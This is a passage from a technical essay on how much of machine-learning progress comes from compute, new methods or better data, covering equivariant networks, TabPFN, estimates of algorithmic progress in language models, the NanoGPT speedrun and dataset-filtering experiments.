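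The four networks differ in more than symmetry, however. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information from four atoms at a time. The unconstrained network also got worse as it got deeper, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training was unstable. A stronger unconstrained design might have kept up better, as Brehmer and colleagues' transformer did. But when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh changed only the level of geometric detail within eSEN, more detail again gave a larger exponent, which is better evidence that geometry matters.

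AlphaFold 3, the 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, is the best-known example of a large model that succeeds without an equivariant design. Brehmer and colleagues recount that its developers found no benefit from equivariant designs and relied on rotated training data instead. We can't tell from its success how much compute an equally well-developed equivariant model would have needed for the same accuracy. For predicting forces between atoms, the evidence favours building the symmetry in, but the advantage depends on the task and on what the alternative is.

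### Tables of business and medical records

Some datasets will never be large. A hospital may have treated only 800 patients with a rare disease, and a bank can't produce more defaults to study. Gradient-boosted decision trees have long been the usual choice for such small tables of data. The method learns only from the table it is given, adding small trees one at a time so that each corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

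TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, according to *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large benchmark. A user supplies labelled rows together with new ones, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. It has already learned which relationships between columns are plausible, so it needs fewer real rows to find the right one.

The first version of TabPFN handled only small classification problems. According to the developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026), version 2 could handle up to 10,000 rows and was the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and TabPFN-3 followed, and the developers say such models are now the strongest on small and medium-sized tables.

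*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) supports this with a comparison on bank data between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost, the best of the conventional methods. TabPFN-3 was better on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether a borrower will default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender will lose. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, TabPFN-3 would do better on at least 13 of 14 datasets about once in 1,100 times. The result on 6 of 7 is much weaker evidence, because one at least that good would happen about once in 16 times.

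On large tables, TabPFN's pretraining on other tables matters less because there are more real examples to learn from, so boosted trees should catch up to some extent. TabPFN's developers say it may work on tables larger than those they have validated, but they claim the best results only within the validated range. For a table with many millions of rows, a researcher should still test boosted trees before replacing them.

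In image recognition, the first transformers did worse than older networks on small datasets. TabPFN does better than older methods on small datasets because it did most of its learning on other data. A new method trained this way can be the better choice when the user's own data is scarce.

### A worked choice between two methods

Suppose a researcher has a million labelled examples and can afford only one training run on all of them. Method A has strong built-in assumptions and method B is more flexible. The researcher first tries both on small random samples and gets these (invented) error rates:

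| Share of the data | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 3% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 16.0% |

A is ahead every time, but B is improving faster. If p is the share of the data in percent, the best-fitting power laws are

error of A = 20.0 × p^(−0.149)

error of B = 26.0 × p^(−0.211)

The curves meet where p^0.062 equals 26/20, at about 70 percent of the data. Just beyond that point, at the full dataset, the predicted errors are 10.1 percent for A and 9.8 percent for B.

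This prediction is very uncertain. If rerunning with another random seed typically changes the error rate by 2 percent of its value, or 0.3 to 0.5 points, the 95 percent interval for the crossing point runs from about 20 percent of the dataset to about 30 times its full size. The two slopes are so similar that a small change in one score moves the crossing a long way. Even if both power laws are correct, the chance that B is better on the full dataset is only about 65 percent.

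The power laws may also have the wrong shape, since they assume that the error eventually falls to zero. If 5 percent of the test labels are wrong, neither method can get its error below 5 percent. Refitting the curves with that limit moves the crossing to about 135 percent of the data, and A wins on the full dataset with an error of 10.7 percent to 10.8. Both versions of the curves pass within 0.15 points of all six scores, so the researcher can't tell from this experiment which is right.

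The scores lean slightly towards B, but not enough to justify choosing it if it costs more to run. Either way, the expected difference is at most 0.3 points. If a difference that small matters, the researcher should run both methods on 30 percent of the data, which would take about 60 percent of the compute of one full run in total. This would reduce the standard error of the predicted ratio of their error rates from about 6 percent to under 4 percent. The researcher should also retune both methods at each size, because the best settings change with scale.

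With 100 million examples instead of one million, B would be the better choice under either fit, because the full dataset would be far larger than both estimated crossing points and larger than the upper end of the 95 percent interval.

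## How much of the efficiency gain in language models came from new methods?

Researchers can also calculate a compute-equivalent gain for many new methods together by comparing the training compute needed to reach the same score in different years. For language models, the best-known estimate is a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the re-tests of individual changes, in which most of the confirmed gains were small.

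### Estimates from published models

Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 popular image networks to measure how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. They found that the compute required fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving about every 16 months.

The result of this approach depends heavily on the performance target. New methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old network can reach it with a little more compute, and decisive when the target is hard, because the old network might never reach it. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate that the choice of target can change the measured pace about tenfold. Their full paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), reports that the compute required for 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute required for 88 percent accuracy halved every 0.7 months.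 These rates are efficiency gains of about 3-fold and 250,000-fold a year.

For their main estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula that predicts performance from compute, data and publication date to over a hundred image networks, rather than using a single performance target. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. They attribute about 45 percent of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45 percent to better methods and 10 percent to more data.

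Anson Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models with published scores on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, and fitted a formula of this form:

L = A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a starting date. Better methods make parameters more effective at rate g and data more effective at rate h. If h is 0.5, for example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens two years after the starting date benefits as much from them as a model from the starting date would from 27 billion. Compute is roughly 6ND, so the compute-equivalent gain grows at the rate g + h.

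Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. The chosen version implies that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving slightly faster, every 7.5 months, gives the 22,000-fold gain for the nine years from 2014 to 2023. The ends of the interval give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 a naive extrapolation and note that they never observe a gain of even 10,000-fold between models in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did, even if the 22,000 is right.

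### Could the estimate be biased?

The formula treats all models published on the same date as equally efficient, although some developers have better methods than others. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can distort the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their methods are.

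The fit overestimates progress from better methods if the companies with the best methods use less text than their rivals. Their models match or beat models trained on much more text, so extra text seems to bring little benefit, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement over the years to methods. If the companies with the best methods use the most text, the fit underestimates that progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45 percent a year, but the estimate was 93 percent when better methods went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 percent when they went with more (a correlation of 0.5).

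The bias could therefore go in either direction, but Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that Ho's estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, while Ho's fit gives about 0.04. The formula obtains h by dividing the yearly improvement in loss by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make h nine times too large. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the total gain from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of 3.

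Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the low exponent has another likely cause. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, which makes exponents look too small. But this shrinks the measured effects of data and time together, so their ratio should barely change. Ho and colleagues also found that including the irreducible loss made no practical difference to the halving time. The low exponent is therefore weak evidence that they overstated progress. The general problem remains, and in a later article for Epoch AI, Ho calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

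Newer estimates of this kind are no more precise. Epoch AI lists four for the main stage of training. Their central values range from 3-fold to 16-fold efficiency gains per year, with uncertainty intervals that extend from below 2-fold to 200-fold. One of the four, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

### Undoing the improvements one at a time

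Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
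| Normalization before each layer's main computation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The 2017 transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| Gated activation functions | Ungated ones | 1.17 |
| RMS norm | Layer norm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | below 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains exaggerates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four kinds of change together (activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule), efficiency fell 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold that multiplication predicts. Replacing an LSTM with the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test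 would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

These figures are approximate. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7. But even with generous estimates from other research of the gains from mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better tokenizers, the total at this scale is only about 76. Ho's 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

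### The LSTM falls further behind

A gain measured on tiny models could be much larger on big ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained the modern transformer, a version of it with the four older components, and an LSTM at a range of sizes on the same web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget.

| Design | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
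|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components introduced since 2017 give a roughly constant gain as compute increases. Switching from SGD to AdamW hardly changed the exponent either. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

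The team then extended the curves to the compute budgets of real models. At 2017 compute levels, they estimated that the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77-fold. Other estimates for that period are mostly lower. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain for a translation task, Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold, and Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

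For 2023 the team used a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. According to the fitted curves, a transformer with the older components would have a reducible loss of about 0.81 at that budget, and an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, or 1,400 times as much. (This figure comes from the rounded exponents in the table. The team's own figure is 1,309.) The gain assumes that researchers split the transformer's compute well between model size and data, which they did not do at first.

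### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. In 2022 the Chinchilla experiments showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake to several causes, including the small size of Kaplan's models, a parameter count that left out the table of word representations, and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training.

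Gundlach and colleagues derive the cost of following the older rule from the published formulas. If the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct, the two rules compare as follows:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 50 million parameters, 3.3 billion tokens | 81 million parameters, 2.1 billion tokens | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 650 million parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
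| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

At the smaller budgets, the two rules are about equally efficient, which helps explain why nobody noticed the problem sooner. At 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model eight times too large and an eighth of the text it should have. The figure for 10^24 is less certain, since Ho and colleagues calculated only a fourfold gain for a model the size of PaLM. It is also unclear which rule many developers followed, so the table shows the gain for a developer who had been following Kaplan's rule exactly.

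At the 2023 budget, the correction is worth a factor of 3.7. Dividing 1,309 by 3.7 leaves about 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers trained under Kaplan's rule. The team's full account for 2023 is:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts layers and newer components | 2.6 | 12% |
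| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The first version of the paper had higher figures, which some summaries still quote. Epoch AI's summary, for example, gives a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

Ho's estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in their exponents could explain the difference. The two figures are fairly close, but that isn't strong support for either, because Ho's interval runs from the hundreds to the millions.

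### Progress compared with what?

If most of the gain came from switching to transformers, and their advantage grows with scale, then part of the measured progress came from using more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary history in which researchers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing until 2025, but keep training larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 levels of compute than at 2018 levels, a comparison with LSTMs shows a further tenfold gain from better methods over those seven years, even though the methods did not change.

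Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of transformers that all have mixture-of-experts layers and differ only in size. Training compute grows at its historical rate, a factor of about 4.1 a year. The models' efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of transformers without those layers. Both measurements are correct, so a rate of progress in methods means little unless the researcher also states which old method is the reference and how much compute the models use.

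It is less clear whether this affected Ho's estimate. A reader of Byrnes's article pointed out that Ho's data include many models of different sizes from after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle show that methods had stopped improving. But compute and publication date rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tested versions of the formula in which the exponents could change over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

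### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The LSTM curve is the weakest part of Gundlach and colleagues' account. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. The power law was fitted only from 10^16 FLOP upwards, so the LSTM's exponent was estimated from about a tenfold range of compute. Finding the LSTM that matches a 2023 transformer requires extending that curve by another eight orders of magnitude.

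The LSTMs were also very small. The largest had 20.5 million parameters, but about 19 million of them were in its table of 50,257 tokens. The recurrent network itself had just over a million, compared with about 16 million outside the table in the largest transformer. Gundlach and colleagues used one recurrent layer because adding a second made the LSTM worse at every size they tried, but nobody knows whether that would hold for LSTMs a thousand times larger.

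Two other choices may have affected the gap in opposite directions. Training passages were only 128 tokens long, which hides much of the transformer's advantage on long texts. But training sent corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, so the LSTM had little opportunity to learn longer connections. This was normal practice for LSTMs, but it may have limited their performance.

The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design at 11 sizes. They also found that removing dropout lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They tuned the other settings less thoroughly, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. They also acknowledge that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well. Nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs.

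Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, a shift of about 0.0065 in one exponent, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. When they held the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changes the predicted losses in the range they measured.

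The finding that LSTMs fall further behind transformers as compute grows is more credible than any of these totals, because Droppo and Elibol's speech experiment supports it and the contrary result in *The Languini Kitchen* is weak. But the xLSTM kept up with transformers, so the 352-fold gain applies only to the plain LSTM, and other recurrent networks may not need so much extra compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which considers what would happen if AI systems did AI research, treats the MIT study as conclusive evidence against models that ignore scale. That claim is too strong, because the study's experiments took only three days on eight graphics processors.

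### Larger gains at small scale

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, suggests that small models can improve quickly, though they should have improved slowly if new methods mainly help large models. Contestants try to train a small language model to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. The time was 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024 and 39.9 seconds after nearly a hundred records. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that it fell to 6.7 seconds in October 2026.

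The record time fell 68-fold, from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds, with no change in the hardware or the target. But the contest measures time, not FLOP, and many of the records came from faster code, lower-precision arithmetic or newer software. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates that, over one short period, changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds and engineering saved about 9. If the same proportions held for the whole reduction, which nobody has shown, learning methods would account for a factor of about 17.

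The speed of the latest record comes from one of the oldest methods in language modelling, counting which tokens follow each short sequence. The machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, do this counting on a collection of 37 billion tokens while the graphics processors train the network. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some test passages that occur only a few times in the collection, such as part of *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, and the record-holding model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the improvement, however, comes from more ordinary phrases. The counts give the model access to far more text than it trains on, so the sixfold reduction in time doesn't mean that the network learns six times as efficiently.

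The speedrun doesn't contradict the MIT experiments, which cover methods introduced up to 2023. Muon and many of the contest's other techniques came later. Contestants also optimize for one model size and one target, and the best optimizers' advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. Still, the contest shows that many people searching can find large gains at a fixed, small scale, and that the few components Gundlach and colleagues tested can't represent everything the field has found.

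Byrnes first guessed that improvements to the learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, had raised efficiency by a factor of 3 to 5. He increased his estimate to about 10, or 30 percent a year, after readers listed techniques that the MIT team had not tested, including newer forms of attention and multi-token prediction.

Byrnes checked his guess against another small-scale result. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy reported, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that training a model as capable as GPT-2 cost about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and better training text. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to hardware prices, 5 to learning methods, 2.5 to faster code and 8 to data. These multiply to 600, but other combinations would fit equally well.

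### Why some models are better than others

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead ask why some language models score higher than others. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted a formula in which a model's score depends on its compute, release period and developer.

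| Factor | Share of differences in scores, depending on the sample |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% in the full sample, 45% among major developers |
| Developer | 14–34% |
| Release period (progress shared by all developers) | 3–10% |
| Unexplained differences between individual models | 32–47% |

The 3 to 10 percent in the third row is the share of the differences between models that better methods explain, not their share of progress over time. All 809 models appeared within two and a half years, but a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Release dates could therefore explain only a small part of the differences, however quickly methods were improving.

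The same analysis does find rapid progress. To get the same score, a model from the first period (ending in September 2023) needed 7.5 times as much compute as one from the last period (beginning in July 2024). The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so efficiency improved by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year, slightly faster than Ho's estimate. This gain reflects more than new methods, because better data and training after the main stage also raise test scores.

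For the best models, compute mattered most. Between the first and last periods, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. They calculate that the growth in compute alone was enough to explain the entire rise in the top score. This agrees with Ho's conclusion that compute contributed more than methods. However, the formula assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale. If a method's benefit grows with compute, some of what they attribute to compute is also due to the method.

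Smaller models can improve greatly without more compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15 percent (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release period. Companies presumably keep using their best methods from one model to the next, so differences this large probably also reflect what each model was for and what data it learned from, including text written by larger models whose own training compute isn't counted.

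## How much of the gain came from better data?

Language models released in 2025 learned from very different text than those released in 2019, and nearly every estimate of progress in methods includes the gain from better text. Ho and colleagues' formula, for example, does not account for text quality. If developers get better at choosing web pages, their models improve without extra compute, and the formula counts the improvement as a better method. Epoch AI defines software progress as any reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from algorithms or data, and admits that the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer.

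One reason to suspect that better data matters is the size of the estimated gains in efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess, with a very wide range, is that models use compute about ten times as efficiently each year, counting gains from the later stages of training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would use compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and the differences in their design don't seem nearly large enough to explain a gain that large.

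### Why held-out loss can't compare datasets

Held-out losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, which complicates testing a new dataset. If each model is tested on text from its own dataset, the model with the most predictable text has the lowest loss. For example, a model trained and tested on a single repeated sentence would have a loss near zero but be useless.

Testing both models on the same text solves that problem but favours the dataset that more closely resembles the test. A model trained on forum posts would probably predict forum posts better than a model trained on textbooks would, and textbooks worse. Researchers therefore often compare datasets by how well models trained on them score on standard tests. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because developers can choose training text that resembles the test questions. A compute-equivalent gain for data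 always depends on what the test covers.

### Millidge's argument

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of counting everything except compute as algorithmic progress. He thinks few recent changes in method have had a large effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", an extra training stage that comes before it. Both depend heavily on new datasets.

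He points to Qwen3, a family of Chinese models from 2025. Its design and training procedure are nearly identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but it performs far better. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from textbook-style text written by other models, also did well for their size. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from AI developers.

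Millidge compares the gains in models' test scores to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests, so scores rise quickly on whatever the tests measure. He suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on experience in the field rather than measurements. Qwen3 was trained on much more text than Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better data from the effect of more data. The revenue of data companies reflects how much developers value data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models.

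The person who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong cited the MIT experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as further support. Commenters objected that Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to changes in method. One added that the experiments measure loss on ordinary text, while better data should matter more for tests of ability. Fogelson, one of the MIT researchers, replied that the team had not claimed that data explains the part of Ho's estimate they couldn't account for. Fogelson thinks many specific changes have produced many specific differences in ability, which are hard to add up in one unit. The poster then corrected the post and has since said that the title claims too much.

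Millidge also proposed settling the question by training old and new methods on old and new datasets with the same compute. He said he would bet that the datasets made the bigger difference.

### Crossing old and new methods with old and new data

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They chose one openly published method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The methods range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. OLMo-2 is an open model with a newer optimizer setup, position encoding, normalization and activation function. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, consists of pages selected from a crawl of the whole web, using a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

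They trained combinations of these at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with the same tokenizer and context length throughout. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used held-out loss to choose the best one, which is legitimate because those models shared a dataset. They then compared the combinations by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. These are the gains at 10^19 FLOP:

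| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| New method | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

Newer datasets and methods did not always do better. The Pile, which has 22 sources such as medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han found this unsurprising, since little of that material helps with everyday questions in English. The Pile might have done better on a test of coding or legal knowledge. GPT-NeoX's method did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had a lower held-out loss on the same web text.

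### Why the two gains don't multiply

If the gains from data and methods multiplied, making both changes would be equivalent to using 44 times the compute. The measured figure is 15, about a third of that, even though Patel and Han report that the two effects are mostly independent.

Their evidence for independence is based on scores rather than compute. They fitted a formula that adds one effect for the method and one for the dataset to the scores of all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and it explained 88 percent of the variation. Such a formula can fit well overall and still fail for the combination that matters here, the newest method with the newest dataset. Suppose that ten times as much compute always adds 5 points. Separate compute gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times then add 5.4 and 2.8 points, or 8.2 in total, while a combined gain of 15 times adds only 5.9. That shortfall of 2.3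 points in one combination would have little effect on a fit to 49 scores.

Part of the shortfall could come from scale. With the new dataset, the old method needs only a twelfth of 10^19 FLOP to match the 2019 combination. Switching to the new method as well reduces the compute by a further factor of only 1.25 (15 divided by 12). Newer methods may help less at such a small budget, or when the data is already good. The shortfall could also be due to chance. If the published error ranges are treated as independent, the gap between 44 and 15 is about 2.4 standard errors, and Patel and Han say that the true uncertainty about methods is larger than their ranges.

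The split between data and methods therefore depends on which change comes first. If all three gains start from the 2019 combination, the possibilities are:

| Order | Gain from data | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset first | 12.0 | 1.25 |
| New method first | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Average of the two, on a logarithmic scale | 7 | 2.1 |

Better data contributes more than the change of method whichever change is made first, but only slightly more when the method changes first. This supports Millidge's bet, though less strongly than comparing 12.0 with 3.7 suggests.

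The experiment also used about 50 million times less compute than the largest training runs. Patel and Han think the main value of many new methods is that they make large runs possible. For example, changes to normalization keep long runs stable, and mixture-of-experts layers make much larger models practical. Little of this helps at 10^19 FLOP. Small models may also benefit more from careful selection of text, because they have less capacity to waste on low-quality text. Both problems would make data look more important than it is in large models.

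The experiment leaves out synthetic data (text written by other models), which could have the opposite effect. Most of its datasets are selections from the same web crawl, so it provides little evidence about entirely new sources. Patel and Han also did only limited tuning, mostly of the learning rate, and OLMo-2 came with published settings for models of this size, which may have favoured the newest method. Their total gain of 15 is far below the nearly 400 that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for six years, partly because the experiment misses improvements that appear only at larger scale.

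### Filtering at larger scale

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested datasets with up to a thousand times more compute. In their contest, everyone uses the same model design and training settings and competes only on the choice of text. Contestants select from 240 trillion tokens, everything the nonprofit Common Crawl had collected from the web before 2023. The models have between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

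The organizers ran 416 experiments of their own to build a strong starting dataset. Even the extraction of text from web pages mattered. Replacing Common Crawl's own extraction with a stricter program raised the score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 20.7 to 24.1, on an average of 22 tests where 0 means guessing. Most of the later gain came from a simple classifier that rates each page and keeps the top 10 percent. The examples of good writing used to train this classifier made a large difference, as these scores for 6.9-billion-parameter models show:

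| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers to instructions, and popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

A model trained on C4, a lightly filtered web dataset from 2019, scored 34.2, so some of these classifiers brought almost no benefit. Human judgments of quality were also of limited use in choosing pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that training on text selected by a classifier gave a score of 53.8 percent, while training directly on the high-quality text that the classifier used as its reference gave 50.1. Filtering evidently helps in other ways besides making the training data resemble a good source.

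Doubling the training text raised the score of the organizers' final dataset by 4.8 points. At that rate, closing the 6.8-point gap between C4 and the best classifier through compute alone would take about 2.7 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues used a similar figure from earlier research, about 3, for the gain from improved datasets.

The gains look larger in comparisons with commercial models. A model trained on the organizers' dataset matched Llama 2 on the 22 tests with a seventh of the compute, and beat it by 5 points on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. A model trained for longer came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for its size, probably so that it would be cheap to use. Almost any competitor would look efficient by comparison, so better data doesn't explain all of the 6.6-fold difference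 in compute.

Data still seems to matter more than small changes in design at 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu cites results from Nvidia in which models trained on a trillion tokens of its Nemotron-CC dataset scored 3 points higher than those trained on DataComp-LM and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Adding Canon layers to a transformer of that size raised its average by 0.8 points, on a different set of tests. However, Allen-Zhu's own plain transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's with the same data and budget, so careful tuning made nearly as much difference as switching from DataComp-LM to Nemotron-CC.

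### Text rewritten by other models

Part of Nemotron-CC is web pages that a language model has rewritten more clearly or as questions and answers. To measure the effect of such text, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. On the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text brought no improvement over web text, and training only on model-written textbooks did notably worse. The benefit was smaller for larger models than for larger datasets.

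They compared against unfiltered web text, so the 5 to 10 probably includes gains that a good filter could have provided. *BeyondWeb* (2025) has a similar problem. The data-curation company DatologyAI trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own dataset, and it needed only 23 billion tokens to match the score of one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered text, a gain of 7.7. Against Nvidia's rewritten text, which also starts from well-chosen pages, the gain was 2.7. DatologyAI sells data curation, and outsiders can't easily check its private dataset. But the dataset's lead over the lightly filtered text stayed near 7 points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, so there was no sign that larger models benefit less.

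These gains don't account for the compute used to rewrite the text. For a model of a given size, reading or writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. If a model the same size as the one being trained rewrites 40 percent of the training text at roughly its original length, that adds about 27 percent to the compute, which would reduce a gain of 7.7 to about 6. Developers can reuse the rewritten text in many training runs, and a smaller model can do the rewriting almost as well. The 27 percent doesn't include the compute used to train the rewriting model.

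Whether rewriting counts as better data is debatable. Rewritten or filtered pages are data, but the procedures that produce them are inventions, much like a new optimizer. The share of progress credited to data can change considerably depending on whether these procedures are counted as data or as methods.

### When the filtered text runs out

The DataComp-LM contest provides 57 times as much raw text as each model trains on, so a contestant can throw away 98 percent and still have enough for the whole run. The ranking of ten datasets was very similar at small and large scales, but every scale had this same surplus of text, which the largest training runs lack. The organizers' filtered dataset holds 3.8 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the largest so far by one estimate, would need 41 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter.

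The developer can repeat the filtered text or use a looser filter. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated data gives a rough estimate of the consequences. The looser filter in this table is RefinedWeb's. It removes spam, repetitive pages and pages in other languages, and would leave about 31 trillion tokens.

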